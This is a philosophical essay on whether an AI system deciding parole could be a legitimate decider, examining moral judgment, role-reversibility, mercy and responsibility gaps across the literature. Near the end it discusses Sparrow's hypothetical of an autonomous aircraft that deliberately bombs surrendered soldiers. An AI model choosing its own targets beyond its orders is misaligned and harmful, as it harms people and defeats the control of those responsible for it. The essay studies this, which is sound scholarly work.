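Adam's case is persuasive largely because Zack is his father. Parole boards, by contrast, assign hearings to whichever members are available, and would remove a member who turned out to be the prisoner's son. They want their members to be interchangeable, which makes a member's position a little more like the mechanic's. The positions still differ, because a member who learns that she kept a harmless man in prison for ten years may well feel remorse, and she would seem callous if she felt none on the grounds that her colleagues would have voted the same way. But her remorse shows that she was answerable for the decision, which is a separate condition from being able to judge. Sparrow had argued in 2007 that machines cannot be answerable because nobody can punish them.

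Moral authority in Sparrow's sense is also different from legitimacy. A man who has served thirty years in prison may have more moral authority on mercy than anyone on the parole board, but he can't release anybody. So Sparrow gives people a reason not to take a machine's moral advice as they would a wise friend's, and he could add that the Americans who rated GPT-4o's advice above a newspaper columnist's were responding to words that didn't come from a person. But he needs a further argument to show that only a decider with moral authority can make binding rulings.

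### Rules, motives and the indifferent official

Purves and colleagues start from a standard for soldiers. As John Danaher summarizes it in *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), soldiers should be able to appreciate moral reasons, respond to them and act on them, and somebody must be morally accountable for what they do. A weapon with no human controller would have to meet this standard itself.

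The first objection is that a machine could make a moral judgment only if programmers wrote human moral judgment into its code, which many moral philosophers doubt anyone could do. Even John Stuart Mill, who thought one principle underlies all of morality, wrote that no rule of conduct is free of exceptions. Most philosophers who defend general principles agree that applying them takes sensitivity and imagination.

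The first objection, that moral judgment resists codification, has lost most of its force. The weapons that Purves and colleagues imagined in 2015 could not play chess, diagnose an illness or pass for human in conversation. Language models can do all three to some degree, and they learn from examples, including the exceptions, instead of following hand-written moral rules. If moral judgment resists codification, that is a reason to distrust hand-written rules and perhaps to expect learning to work better. The philosophers claimed that people cannot state morality as a usable set of rules, and a model's billions of numbers are not a set of rules in that sense, even if someone could call them a very long code.

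The second one has not, because it applies even to a weapon that always chooses the right target. Purves and colleagues compare such a weapon to a sociopathic soldier who is unmoved by the harm he does but kills only people the rules of war allow him to kill. They also describe a racist soldier who fights because he hates the enemy's race but also breaks no rule. Most people would be uneasy about sending either man to war. Armies sometimes enlist sociopaths by mistake, but Purves and colleagues think recruiting them as a matter of policy would be much worse, and deploying autonomous weapons would be a policy.

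A parole board could have members like these two soldiers. Suppose one member hates a religious minority but, for fear of exposure, votes as fairness requires in every case. If this hatred came to light, courts would often order new hearings, since they do not let a biased tribunal's decision stand merely because the evidence supports it. Another member feels nothing for prisoners or the public and applies the criteria carefully because the job pays well. No court would reopen her cases. The law disqualifies decision-makers for bad motives but doesn't usually require good ones. A machine with no motives is closer to the indifferent member than to the bigot.

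Purves and colleagues think their objection always counts against deploying such weapons but does not justify an absolute prohibition, because other reasons can outweigh it, for instance if the weapons made significantly fewer moral or practical mistakes than soldiers. This contradicts the third step of the ban argument, that better outcomes cannot make up for the defect. In the parole case, someone who accepted their view would have to weigh the machine's lack of moral motives against 300 wrong decisions a year, and could reasonably choose the machine.

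### Reckoning and judgment

For Smith, judgment is deliberative thought "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", and it must be dispassionate, by which he meant fair and open-minded, not indifferent. Someone who judges has to distinguish the world from their picture of it and care whether the picture is right. Suppose a prison file records an assault on a guard, and the prisoner insists that another man with the same surname did it. A good board member wants to know what happened. A reckoning system, as Smith describes it, processes the file, and whether the file is true makes no difference to it.

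In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, a friend of Smith's for over 30 years, endorses his 2019 claim that no approach to AI had even begun to deal with judgment. She adds that models cannot reliably handle situations their training doesn't cover, and that chatbots have no self for which anything is at stake.

Her point about unfamiliar situations is empirical, and it gets weaker as models improve. A current model might well notice the problem with the surname and ask for the guard's statement. Smith would probably answer that the model still didn't care who had attacked the guard. That may be true, but if no performance could count as evidence of caring, then a lack of caring doesn't predict any particular failure. Defenders of the first condition would have to explain what is wrong with a correct parole decision that accounts for every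 oddity in the file but is made without anyone caring.

Smith also called judgment the standard to which human thinking "should aspire", so he did not assume that people always reach it. A board member with forty files to finish before lunch is mostly reckoning. If a legitimate decision requires actual judgment, many human decisions are illegitimate. The board's decisions could still qualify if the ability to judge were enough, but that ability might not help a prisoner whose case the board didn't think about properly.

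Another use of the distinction is to divide the work, leaving reckoning to machines and judgment to people. Davis (2019), in *Artificial Wisdom?*, proposes something similar for courts. He assumes that AI will eventually surpass people at every factual task, including predicting what judges will do. But he borrows the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's idea that interpreting law means asking both how well a reading fits existing statutes and cases and how morally justified it would be. A machine could become very good at assessing fit, but a judge already needs some moral view to decide whether to rely on a statute's plain text or its history, so the two questions are hard to separate.

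Davis suspects that machines will never answer the moral question, because moral judgment may need a first-person perspective. He argues that science describes the world from outside and has not accounted for consciousness, free will or a unified self as people experience them from inside. Since AI is a product of science, it may lack these things, and more computing power would not help. He offers this as the beginning of an argument. Its weak point is that science also describes human brains from outside, and people have a first-person perspective even if those descriptions leave it out. So we can't infer from a gap in scientific explanation which physical systems have such a perspective.

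### Torrecilla Pinero's axioms

Torrecilla Pinero, of the University of Extremadura in Spain, tries to prove that nobody can delegate moral decisions. *Foundations for a Critique of Processual Reason* is a manifesto with five axioms, each with a philosophical pedigree:

1. Persons and things belong to different categories (Boethius, Aquinas).
2. No technical procedure can replace moral judgment (Aristotle, who distinguished practical wisdom from technical skill).
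3. A person is an end in itself (Kant).
4. Responsibility is part of what makes someone a moral subject (Lévinas, Jonas).
5. Persons can begin something new (Arendt, who called this capacity natality).

The manifesto derives eight theorems from these "with logical necessity". One is that moral decisions cannot be delegated, and another is that the opposition between humanism and materialism is a better political axis than left and right.

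In a companion article on AI governance, Torrecilla Pinero allows algorithms to assist human deliberation but says that delegation "dissolves the very subject who judges". The article, which uses risk scoring in criminal justice as one of its two test cases, derives four principles of governance: non-delegability, contestability, reversibility and subsidiarity. The last three terms generally mean that those affected can challenge a decision, that someone can undo it, and that it stays at the lowest level able to make it. Ramos-Zaga, in *Normative Principles for the Legal Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, also bases a theory of regulation on a radical distinction between human beings and artificial systems.

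The proof depends on the second axiom, which already contains most of the conclusion. Anyone who thinks that a sufficiently good procedure could amount to moral judgment can simply reject that axiom. It is also unclear what "non-delegable" rules out. Few people object when a legislature hands parole decisions to a board or a dying man lets his sister decide when to end his treatment, yet both are delegating moral decisions. Presumably Torrecilla Pinero would allow this because a person still does the judging. But then what matters is that a person judges, which the argument was supposed to establish.

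A second companion article makes the position less clear. In it, Torrecilla Pinero concludes that the legitimacy of using an AI system depends on whether the institution treats people as ends, not on the system's properties. The example is a cochlear implant, which supports a person's agency if it is meant to restore hearing but undermines that agency if it is meant to help a worker take in more instructions from an algorithm. By that test, a prison service that sincerely wanted to release everyone it safely could might be entitled to use the parole machine. Torrecilla Pinero could reply that no institution treats people as ends once it lets a machine judge them, but then the institution's purpose would make no difference in the cases that matter most here.

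### Whether training can produce a value that is not for sale

In *Agency and Architectural Limits*, Sarma (2026) argues from how developers train language models and avoids questions about consciousness. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. Each answer gets a single score that combines accuracy, politeness and safety. According to Sarma, a system built this way will trade any value for enough of another, but norms can govern an agent only if it treats some things as impermissible whatever the benefit.

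Sarma also thinks that such an agent must be able to stop when it reaches a boundary. If an aircraft's instruments contradict each other in a storm, the autopilot keeps optimizing with meaningless inputs. A human pilot stops because continuing is impermissible, not because stopping scores higher. Sarma concludes that no future fix can turn systems trained to optimize into agents.

The proof relies on the premise that maximizing an objective determines everything the system does. That describes training better than use. When a trained model processes a parole file, it passes the text through fixed weights and produces probabilities for the next word, without using the scoring model to pick the best answer. Training shaped those weights, but a process that optimizes one quantity can produce something that doesn't optimize it, just as natural selection, which favors only reproductive success,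 produced people who keep vows of celibacy.

Even a system that did maximize a single score could refuse to break a prohibition in exchange for a benefit. Suppose the score is an action's benefit, which never exceeds 10, minus a penalty of 11 if the action breaks the prohibition. Refusing to act scores 0, and breaking the prohibition scores at most −1, so the system always refuses. Sarma dismisses infinite penalties as mathematically unstable, but a finite penalty of 11 has the same effect. Sarma could say that the system still refuses for the wrong kind of reason, only because refusing scores higher. That reply would turn a claim about what such systems can do into a claim about their motives, much like the second objection of Purves and colleagues.

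Part of Sarma's claim does hold for language models. Developers often add a term to the training objective that keeps the trained model close to the original. In the ideal result of such training, a forbidden answer is still possible, but its odds against a permitted one shrink by a factor of *e*^(*g*/β), where *g* is the gap between their scores and β is the weight on staying close to the original. With a gap of 10 and β equal to 1, the factor is about 22,000. If both answers started out equally likely, a machine deciding 10,000 parole cases a year would give the forbidden one about once every two years.

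A separate program could block a forbidden answer, such as an order keeping someone in prison after her sentence has ended. Sarma would call this a rule and not a norm, since norms also apply to situations that nobody foresaw. But human boards sometimes break norms too, so an occasional violation can't by itself disqualify a decision-maker. Parole also requires weighing liberty against public safety, which is the kind of trade-off that Sarma associates with machines. Sarma acknowledges that the proof would not apply to an artificial system if maximizing an objective did not determine everything it did, so the argument excludes at most one way of building machines.

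### Agency without a mind or feelings

Other philosophers deny that moral agency requires the inner life most of these critics have in mind. In 2004 Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed that an agent is anything that interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without outside prompting, and can adapt its rules for doing so. They count it as a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil, whether or not it has a mind. This definition is broad enough that a spam filter that learns from experience might qualify, because it could hide a job offer from someone who badly needs work. Critics can accept that the parole machine is an agent in this sense and still deny that it judges anyone.

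In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) calls this kind of account "highly revisionary" and tries to reach a similar result with stricter criteria. Semler asks whether a robot could be a moral agent if it had every capacity except consciousness, meaning that there would be nothing it is like to be the robot. Semler argues that it could, because moral agency requires acting intentionally, having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons and understanding morality, and none of these four capacities depends on consciousness.

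The argument about action starts from the standard theory, on which an action is intentional if beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Someone who believes that Switzerland is a country doesn't usually feel anything as a result, though the belief may lead her to pack her passport. Wanting a marker to write on a whiteboard need not involve a feeling either. So a robot could have such states, and act on them, without any experience. A moral agent also has to apply concepts such as wrongness in sophisticated ways, and probably has to distinguish moral rules from mere conventions. Semler does not claim that any existing AI system can do this.

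Consciousness seems most relevant to concepts such as pain. A judge who has never suffered may know a great deal about what prison does to people and still seem to be missing something. Her lack of experience might lead her to underestimate how bad another year in prison would be. If so, it would show up as errors, and a machine that made fewer errors than the board would have found some way around the problem. The critic might instead say that her lack of experience matters even if it never affects a decision, but would then have to explain why it wrongs the prisoner.

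Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) go further in *Artificial Persons*, arguing that a machine without feelings could be a person. They start from John Rawls, who held that someone counts as a full and equal member of society in matters of political justice if they have two *moral powers*. One is the capacity for a sense of justice, which includes being able to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them. The other is the capacity for a conception of the good, which means being able to form, revise and pursue a view of what is worth having in life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. They also think liberals should not simply add sentience to the requirements, because Rawls designed his conception of the person not to depend on disputed theories of the mind.

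Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not believe that current systems have the two powers, or that later ones will develop them spontaneously. They think developers would have to build the powers in deliberately, and the system would have to persist over time, since a person exercises the powers over a whole life. They say this may soon be possible, but also that such systems "may never" exist. If one is ever built, they tentatively favor accepting it as a person while rethinking what humans and artificial persons would owe each other, since the two would differ in many ways, including what it takes for them to continue existing.

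If either paper is right, the first condition cannot support a permanent ban, because machines might come to meet it. But a parole system with both moral powers would be a person with claims of its own, so the state could not simply assign it 10,000 hearings a year as if it were equipment. It also would not automatically have the right to hear them, since most human adults have both moral powers and hardly any of them may release a prisoner.

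### Deciding without judging

Even if all these replies fail and no machine will ever make a moral judgment, it doesn't follow that machines should not be allowed to make binding decisions, because people already live under decisions that involve no judgment of the individual case. In December 1969 the United States drew birth dates from a glass container to set the order in which it would draft young men during the Vietnam War. Nobody had considered whether any particular man born on September 14, the first date drawn, ought to go. A statute that sets the voting age at 18 likewise excludes a well-informed 17-year-old, and a judge has to impose a mandatory sentence whatever she thinks of the defendant. People have objected strongly to the draft and to mandatory sentences, but not because a lottery or a statute can't make moral judgments.

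The obvious explanation is that humans made the moral judgments in advance, when they wrote these procedures. Somebody decided that an equal chance was a fair way to share the burden of the draft, and legislators decided that a certain crime deserved at least ten years. Sparrow describes AI in much the same way when he concludes that, if machines cannot be ethical, their designers or users do all the ethics. The parole machine's decisions would then express what the ministry judged when it adopted the machine, and a defender of the ban would have to explain why they are less legitimate than a mandatory sentence.

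One difference is how much the humans have judged. A legislator who votes for a ten-year minimum knows what she has decided about everyone who will commit the crime. The organizers of a lottery don't know who will lose, but they know and have accepted the principle that will settle it. A ministry that adopts a trained parole model may know neither the results nor the principle. It has seen the error rates but may not know how the model weighs remorse.

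Human lawmakers often haven't considered what their laws end up deciding. Legislators vote for bills they haven't read, and courts apply old statutes to situations that their authors never imagined. But anyone can read a statute and argue about it, and when it doesn't settle a case, a judge has to fill the gap and usually has to defend her answer. When a model fills a gap, the answer comes from its training, and perhaps nobody ever considered the question. Publishing detailed standards for the model to apply would narrow the difference, but the machine would still do part of the weighing, as it would under Moor's proposal to reserve basic values for humans.

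Human authorship isn't enough to make a procedure legitimate, either. If a legislature openly voted to release 3,000 of the 10,000 prisoners by lot, everyone would understand the principle and humans would have chosen it, but it would be a terrible way to decide parole. Lotteries are fair when people have equal claims or when nobody can tell their claims apart, but prisoners differ in ways that matter. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 1976, when it struck down North Carolina's mandatory death sentence for first-degree murder partly because the law left no room to consider the individual defendant. The Court still allows mandatory prison terms for adults, so it has not required individual judgment for every severe punishment.

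A binding decision therefore doesn't always need a decider that can judge. Where people's claims differ and no rule settles them, something has to respond to the differences, and in the example the parole machine does so more accurately than the board. Critics who say the machine must also understand what it is responding to need to explain what a prisoner loses if it doesn't. A prisoner has an obvious complaint if the machine wrongly refuses her parole, but if the refusal is right, she would have to show that the state owed her more than the right answer. The arguments from a judge's life, motives and concern for the truth are mostly about the judge rather than what the prisoner is owed.

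## Whether a judge must be subject to the same judgment

Perhaps the state owes a prisoner a judge who lives under the same rules as she does. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, the American law professors Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) defend a demanding version of this condition, role-reversibility, which requires that she and her judge could have traded places. People often defend human judges because they catch errors that machines miss. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson expect that defense to "wear thin" as technology improves, so they ask what reason would remain for keeping human judges if machines caught those errors too.

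### Judgment as self-rule

Those who think a judge must be subject to the same judgment argue that two officials can read the same file, apply the same rule and reach the same result, yet do different things if only one of them is subject to the rule. On this account, a parole board member who would face the same hearing if she went to prison is enforcing a restriction on everyone, including herself, while an official to whom the rule could never apply is enforcing it only on other people.

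Brennan-Marquez and Henderson connect this to democracy, where citizens share responsibility for judgment rather than wait for it as if from an oracle. *Empathy, Democracy, and the Rule of Law* (2019), Frank Pasquale's review of their paper in the online journal Jotwell, quotes the words they give to the judge: the decision "reflects constraints that we have decided to impose on ourselves", and someone else happens to be the one who must answer to them. The person judged should be able to say the reverse, that citizens run this process themselves and someone else happens to be running it today. If both can say so, a conviction is a form of self-government.

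Brennan-Marquez and Henderson take the criminal jury as their model. Jurors serve for one trial and then go back to living under the law they applied, and any of them could be the defendant in a later trial. They think this is valuable even when a jury reaches the same verdict a professional judge would have reached. They claim that it explains some of the jury's core features and is among the best reasons to keep juries, but not that juries arose for this reason.

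A machine judge resembles a monarch or a ruling caste. A wise monarch may give her subjects excellent justice, but she will never be subject to the same judgment.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson say that a legal system will be ready for robot jurors and judges when it has robot defendants, so their argument does not depend on anything special about human beings. In 2025, law students at the University of North Carolina argued a fictional robbery case to a jury of ChatGPT, Grok and Claude, and the legal news site Above the Law concluded that chatbots could not replace human jurors one for one. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would have objected even if the three had deliberated flawlessly, because none of them could stand trial for robbery.

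Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue that role-reversibility is a principled reason to keep certain kinds of judgment human, even if machines come to produce better results in every respect. Their argument would support a ban "even if the technology works", but only if role-reversibility matters enough to justify the extra mistakes human judges would make.

### What would count as a robot defendant

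A legislature could make a machine that decides parole liable to prosecution for fraud, with a penalty of five years on a disconnected server. No prisoner would feel that the machine now shared her position, so legal liability can't be enough by itself.

On Pasquale's reading, the problem is that a machine cannot experience punishment as a human being would. This goes further than Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's condition that deciders should be susceptible to the impact of decisions. But it is hard to see what impact a decision could have on something for which nothing goes well or badly. A robot defendant would probably have to be a moral patient, and the robot judge would have to be the same kind of being.

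An AI judge might not have to feel pain to be punished. The artificial persons that Howells-Whitaker and Lazar describe would have plans of their own, and confinement could wreck those plans even if it did not hurt. But a system that does not age might lose very little from ten years of confinement, while a human prisoner loses a large part of her adult life. A fair legislature would then have to set different sentences for machines, so the machine judge would no longer live under quite the same rules as the people it sentenced.

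The power to shut down or retrain a misbehaving machine would not fill the gap, because it resembles dismissal. A board member who loses her post for taking bribes has suffered for judging badly, but she has not been in the prisoner's position. Retraining also makes it harder to imagine the machine and the prisoner trading places. According to *What is it like to be a Judge*, an undated preprint, a model that decides a case may be gone before the appeal, leaving no lasting party that could owe the prisoner anything. Human judges retire and die too, but the police could arrest a judge at any point in her career.

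### Judges who will never change places

Human judges do not meet the condition very well either. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, point out that judges and administrators often hold their posts for years and decide about people much less fortunate than themselves. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can reply that it is enough that the roles might have been reversed. Sparks and Jayaram answer with an imaginary society that picks a few children at random and makes them rulers for life, with wide discretion over how to interpret the law. Anyone could have been picked, yet it would be hard to see the rulers' decisions as the outcome of democracy.

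Brennan-Marquez and Henderson treat role-reversibility as a matter of degree, so they could say that the lifetime rulers have some of it and jurors have much more. That is a fair answer, but they would still need to say how much is enough.

Deportation hearings test how remote the possibility of trading places can be. The judge is usually a citizen, and the state may not lawfully deport its own citizens. She could have been in the immigrant's place only if she had been born somewhere else or to other parents. If that possibility is enough, almost any human could judge any other, and the condition comes close to simply requiring that judges be human, which Brennan-Marquez and Henderson did not want. If it isn't enough, neither the deportation judge nor a machine meets the condition.

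Children are an easier case. Prosecutors in England and Wales can charge a ten-year-old, who will not be eligible to sit on a jury for years. But the judge was once ten, and the child may later be a juror, so each can hold both positions over a lifetime. A defendant with a permanent and severe intellectual disability may never be able to judge anyone, although the judge could become disabled and face the same law. Most people would probably still accept her as his judge, but self-rule doesn't explain why, because he has no part in running the process.

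Being subject to the same judgment seems to be one thing that can help make a judge legitimate, rather than a requirement for every judge. A Swiss arbitrator may settle a dispute between a Brazilian company and a Japanese one under English law without belonging to any of the communities involved, and this is uncontroversial because the companies agreed to it. Defendants before the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal had not agreed to be tried there. Its presidents included judges from Jamaica and Malta, who ran almost no risk of being tried there themselves because it could try only crimes committed in the former Yugoslavia. Some of the accused rejected its authority, but its supporters could cite its UN Security Council mandate and its procedures, and few of them thought it needed judges who could have been defendants.

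Tasioulas (2023), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, offers a rival account of reciprocity that handles these cases better. On his account, citizens guide their conduct by the law, officials guide their decisions by the same law, and each side recognizes the other as able to reason about it. The two sides don't have to trade places. In a trial, the parties argue their case and the judge shows in her reasons that she has taken their arguments into account. The deportation judge and the judge from Malta can both do that. But this reciprocity depends on the judge's abilities rather than on what could happen to her, so it faces the same disputes as the claim that machines cannot make moral judgments. Tasioulas also accepts that better results can outweigh reciprocity, and he expects different answers for different areas of law.

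### Whether machines could serve the same ends

Another reply is that human judges should be role-reversible but machines need not be. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) argues in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves substantive ends, and that AI judges might achieve those ends in another way. Many safeguards are likewise means to an end. For example, courts make judges disclose their investments so that they don't rule on companies they partly own, and disclosure would be pointless for a judge that couldn't own anything.

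Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues against AI judges on other grounds in a 2024 paper, *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*. The monster in the title studies patterns in older texts to predict, word for word, what a human judge would have written. If someone asks why Tom must pay Chris ten shillings, the monster can only cite those patterns, which do nothing to justify the ruling.

Whether his 2023 reply succeeds depends on what the ends are, and the writings on role-reversibility suggest at least four besides mercy.

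One reason to require that judges be subject to the same judgment is to encourage restraint. People who may be judged the same way have a selfish reason not to be harsh. A machine has no such reason, but legislators, who live under the criminal law themselves, could decide how cautious it should be, test it on old parole cases to see how many prisoners it refuses, and adjust it. A legislator who never expects to go to prison may well choose a harsh setting, but she would also appoint a harsh parole board. Machines could probably serve this purpose about as well as people do.

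Another possible requirement is that the judge feel how grave the decision is for the person it affects. Part of this is conduct, such as reading the whole file and remembering that another year in prison is a long time. A machine may do this better than a parole board that has already heard thirty cases that day. If the feeling matters apart from the conduct, a machine without feelings cannot supply it, though the prisoner is then claiming a kind of respect.

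Self-rule is harder to secure. Citizens can regard a decision as their own without making it themselves, as they did when a draft lottery sent men to war. Sparks and Jayaram think that an automated system could express the will of citizens if their representatives adopted it, people could contest its decisions, and the system considered only factors that everyone could accept. The oldest form of the ideal, that lawmakers must obey their own laws, would also survive, because a minister who adopted the parole machine would be subject to it if a court sent him to prison. But citizens can hardly regard a rule as their own if nobody ever considered it, and perhaps nobody considered how the machine weighs remorse.

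Sparks and Jayaram most value being able to judge the judge. A prisoner can blame and resent a board member, who will probably feel it. She can criticize a machine but can't sensibly resent it, and its designers can say, sometimes truthfully, that they did not foresee her case. Sparks and Jayaram compare this to dealing with a clerk who has no discretion, when one can complain but has nobody to blame. They aren't sure that democracy needs blame as well as criticism, and remark that society "isn't like a marriage". People can't sensibly blame or resent a machine without a will. But being able to blame and resent a judge doesn't require judge and judged to change places, because the subjects of the lifetime rulers could resent them freely.

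Sparks and Jayaram also think the comparison with a caste gets something backwards. A caste system is degrading because it ranks some people above others, and no one ranks below a machine. A citizen whom the police search on "reasonable suspicion" depends on an officer's will, even if the officer means well. A prisoner before a human board has reason to worry about its mood and show it deference, but she has no such worry before the machine. This is an advantage only if officials can't quietly adjust the machine between hearings. If they can, she depends on their will instead and may not know who they are.

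### Mercy

In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, law professors Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) also argue that role-reversibility makes it easier for a judge to show mercy, that a humane legal system depends on mercy, and that mercy is "impossible, even in principle, to automate". A judge who thinks she might have been the defendant has a reason to go easier on him than he deserves.

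Brennan-Marquez put the point about automation less strongly in a February 2026 lecture. According to UConn School of Law's summary, *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), justice concerns what people deserve, while mercy is undeserved and legal rules cannot fully explain it. Mercy will therefore be "far harder to automate", but not necessarily impossible.

The stronger claim has some logic. Suppose the ministry writes a rule that the machine must release any prisoner over 70 who is dying. A dying prisoner of 75 is then entitled to release, and giving people what they are entitled to is justice rather than mercy. Any other rule for mercy would also create an entitlement. But a language model doesn't need a rule for every case, and could recommend leniency for a prisoner whose story resembles nothing in the ministry's guidelines. Critics would say this isn't mercy because the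 model feels no compassion. They may be right, but then mercy requires compassion, and a judge might have that without being subject to the law she applies.

Seneca, whom Henderson and Brennan-Marquez cite as an authority, wrote his treatise on mercy for the emperor Nero, with whom no Roman subject could have changed places. According to Merlin CCC's *Seneca on Clemency, or Mercy* (2023), Seneca opens by telling Nero that mercy will make his people honor and obey him. Presidents and governors also have far more power than the criminals they pardon. Mercy seems to require power over someone, and the people who granted it have often been in no danger of needing it themselves.

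Imagining oneself in the defendant's place can also make mercy unfair. *Mercy in Extremis, In-Group Bias, and Stranger Blindness* argues that judges and prosecutors are especially likely to favor people like themselves. A board member who used to be an accountant may find it easy to imagine having embezzled money but very hard to imagine having robbed a shop for heroin. If she shows mercy only when she can imagine herself in the offender's place, she will release the embezzler but not the addict.

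Some legal theorists would not regret the loss of mercy. Gray (2024), in *Mercy in Context*, cites Jeffrie Murphy, who called it a vice born of sentimentality, and Dan Markel, who argued that it undermines a norm of reciprocity and fair dealing. Markel's objection is awkward for Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, because role-reversibility is also supposed to express reciprocity between equals. *Mercy in Context* also reports Martha Nussbaum's defense of mercy, which she compares to the way people read novels, taking in a person's whole life and its hardships before judging a single act. Current models can process a life story, but the studies of how they judge personal conflicts suggest that their verdict may depend on who tells it.

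A second kind of mercy, critical mercy, might be easier to automate but riskier. *Critical Mercy in Criminal Law* (2023) distinguishes beneficent mercy, which spares people harsh treatment they deserve, from critical mercy, which treats them justly when an unjust rule demands something harsher. The federal judges who declined to apply the Kansas damages cap may have had a similar motive. Developers could try to train a model to depart from unjust rules too, but the ministry would have a machine that sets aside any of the legislature's laws it judges unjust, a much greater power than deciding parole.

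Machines could also change what people expect of a court. Re and Solow-Niederman, in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, predict that AI judges will encourage a shift from "equitable justice", which leaves room for discretionary moral judgment, to "codified justice", which emphasizes uniform rules. People who grew up with the parole machine might think nothing is lost when a court lacks mercy, but they could be mistaken.

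The ministry could answer the mercy argument without giving every hearing back to people. It could let the machine decide and give a human panel the power to release anyone the machine refuses, but never to keep in prison anyone it frees. But if the machine refused 6,000 prisoners a year and the panel read 600 files, nine in ten of those refused would have no real chance of mercy, and the panel would have to choose whose files to read.

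### The board, the machine and the jury

The parole machine fails the condition because nobody will ever send it to prison. The board narrowly passes. Its members are subject to the criminal law and would face a parole hearing if they broke it, but many of them would find this hard to imagine. The prisoner has often lost the chance to judge anyone, since American federal courts generally exclude people with felony convictions from juries unless their civil rights have been restored. On the looser reading, she still meets the condition because she could once have been a juror.

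If the board's advantage is this small, it probably could not justify 300 additional wrong decisions a year. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson intend their argument to hold even when machines get better results, so a supporter might keep the board even if the machine's error rate fell to 1%, or 900 fewer mistakes a year than the board makes. Anyone who would accept the machine at 1% but not at 7% has to explain what error rate is low enough and why.

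Research on existing tools doesn't settle how large the real gain would be. Dyevre's *Man and Machine* (2026) reviews the research on AI in pretrial, sentencing and parole decisions and concludes that decision aids have changed what judges decide before trial and at sentencing only modestly, if at all. But judges can ignore a decision aid, so its effects are weak evidence of what would happen if the machine decided.

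Someone who took role-reversibility seriously would not be content with the present parole board. The obvious reform is a jury of citizens chosen by lot, including former prisoners. If such juries decided 12% of cases wrongly, they would make 200 more mistakes a year than the board and 500 more than the machine. Each mistake would keep someone in prison who should be released or release someone who should not be. A supporter of the condition who would not accept the jury's extra mistakes has little reason to accept 300 more mistakes than the machine makes for the sake of a board that meets the condition less well.

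## Whether a decider must be able to bear the consequences

Many people think that anyone who decides another person's fate should have something to lose by deciding badly, and a machine seems to have nothing to lose. This view underlies the condition that a legitimate decider must be able to bear the consequences of its decisions. The condition requires more than living under the same rules as everyone else. A judge who lives under those rules faces prison if she robs a shop, but that doesn't determine what happens to her if she wrongly keeps someone else in prison.

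### Four ways of bearing consequences

"Bearing the consequences" can mean at least four things, and a machine's owner can take over some of them but not others.

- **Punishment.** Operators can shut down or retrain a present AI system, but there is no good evidence that this is bad for the system. A court can punish the owner for the owner's own wrongdoing, such as hiding a known defect. Nobody can undergo punishment for someone else, though. If a mother goes to prison in her son's place, she suffers and he gets away with it.
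- **Giving reasons.** A language model can write reasons for refusing parole and answer questions about them, although the reasons it writes may not be what produced the refusal. Its owner can explain why it chose the system and what standards it set, but often not why this prisoner has to stay.
- **Remorse.** A model can write a moving apology, which is weak evidence of remorse because it learned from apologies that people wrote. The owner may feel remorse about having used the system. Nobody can feel it on another's behalf.
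- **Repair.** A present system has no money to pay a victim, but its owner can pay, and so can an insurer or the state. Someone else can take this over completely, as far as repair is possible at all. No payment gives back a year spent in prison.

Most of the philosophical dispute over whether a decider must be able to bear the consequences is about blame and punishment. If compensating people for harm were all that mattered, the state could meet the condition by setting aside a fund.

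### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that people can justly hold someone responsible only for what she controls. To have control, she must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely between alternatives. With ordinary machines, the operating manual determines who has control, because the operator can learn from it what the machine will do. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, since everyone knows how candles work, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

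A machine that keeps learning after it is sold upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The operator gave no wrong command, and the manufacturer could not have predicted what the elevator would do after it changed its own settings. Matthias argues that this leaves a responsibility gap because "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them. Most language models keep the same settings while in use, so a parole machine built on one would not change between hearings, but officials still could not predict its answer in a new case without running it.

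Matthias accepts that some harms are nobody's fault. If a NASA technician is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute radio delay, and it falls into a hole, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. He worries that machines will make such cases far more common.

I think his argument moves too quickly from single outcomes to the system as a whole. Another of his examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in places without a pathologist. Its designers chose to accept more false alarms to make it very unlikely to miss a cancer. They can't know which healthy patients will get frightening news, but they know some will. A ministry that adopts the parole machine likewise knows to expect about 700 wrong decisions a year, and it can influence whether most of them are refusals or releases. It is responsible for that choice even if it can't explain why a particular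 prisoner is one of the 700. According to The Irish Times (2023), Matthias has since said that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes a similar argument about war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would be tried for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should be tried when the aircraft does it.

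The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. Even if they didn't, a system that learns from experience can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged, and Sparrow thinks blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer is a better candidate for blame. An officer who orders an artillery strike accepts the risk that some shells will land in the wrong place, and she is responsible if they do. But if the aircraft really chooses its own targets, rather than just missing the ones it was given, punishing the officer means punishing her for a choice she didn't make.

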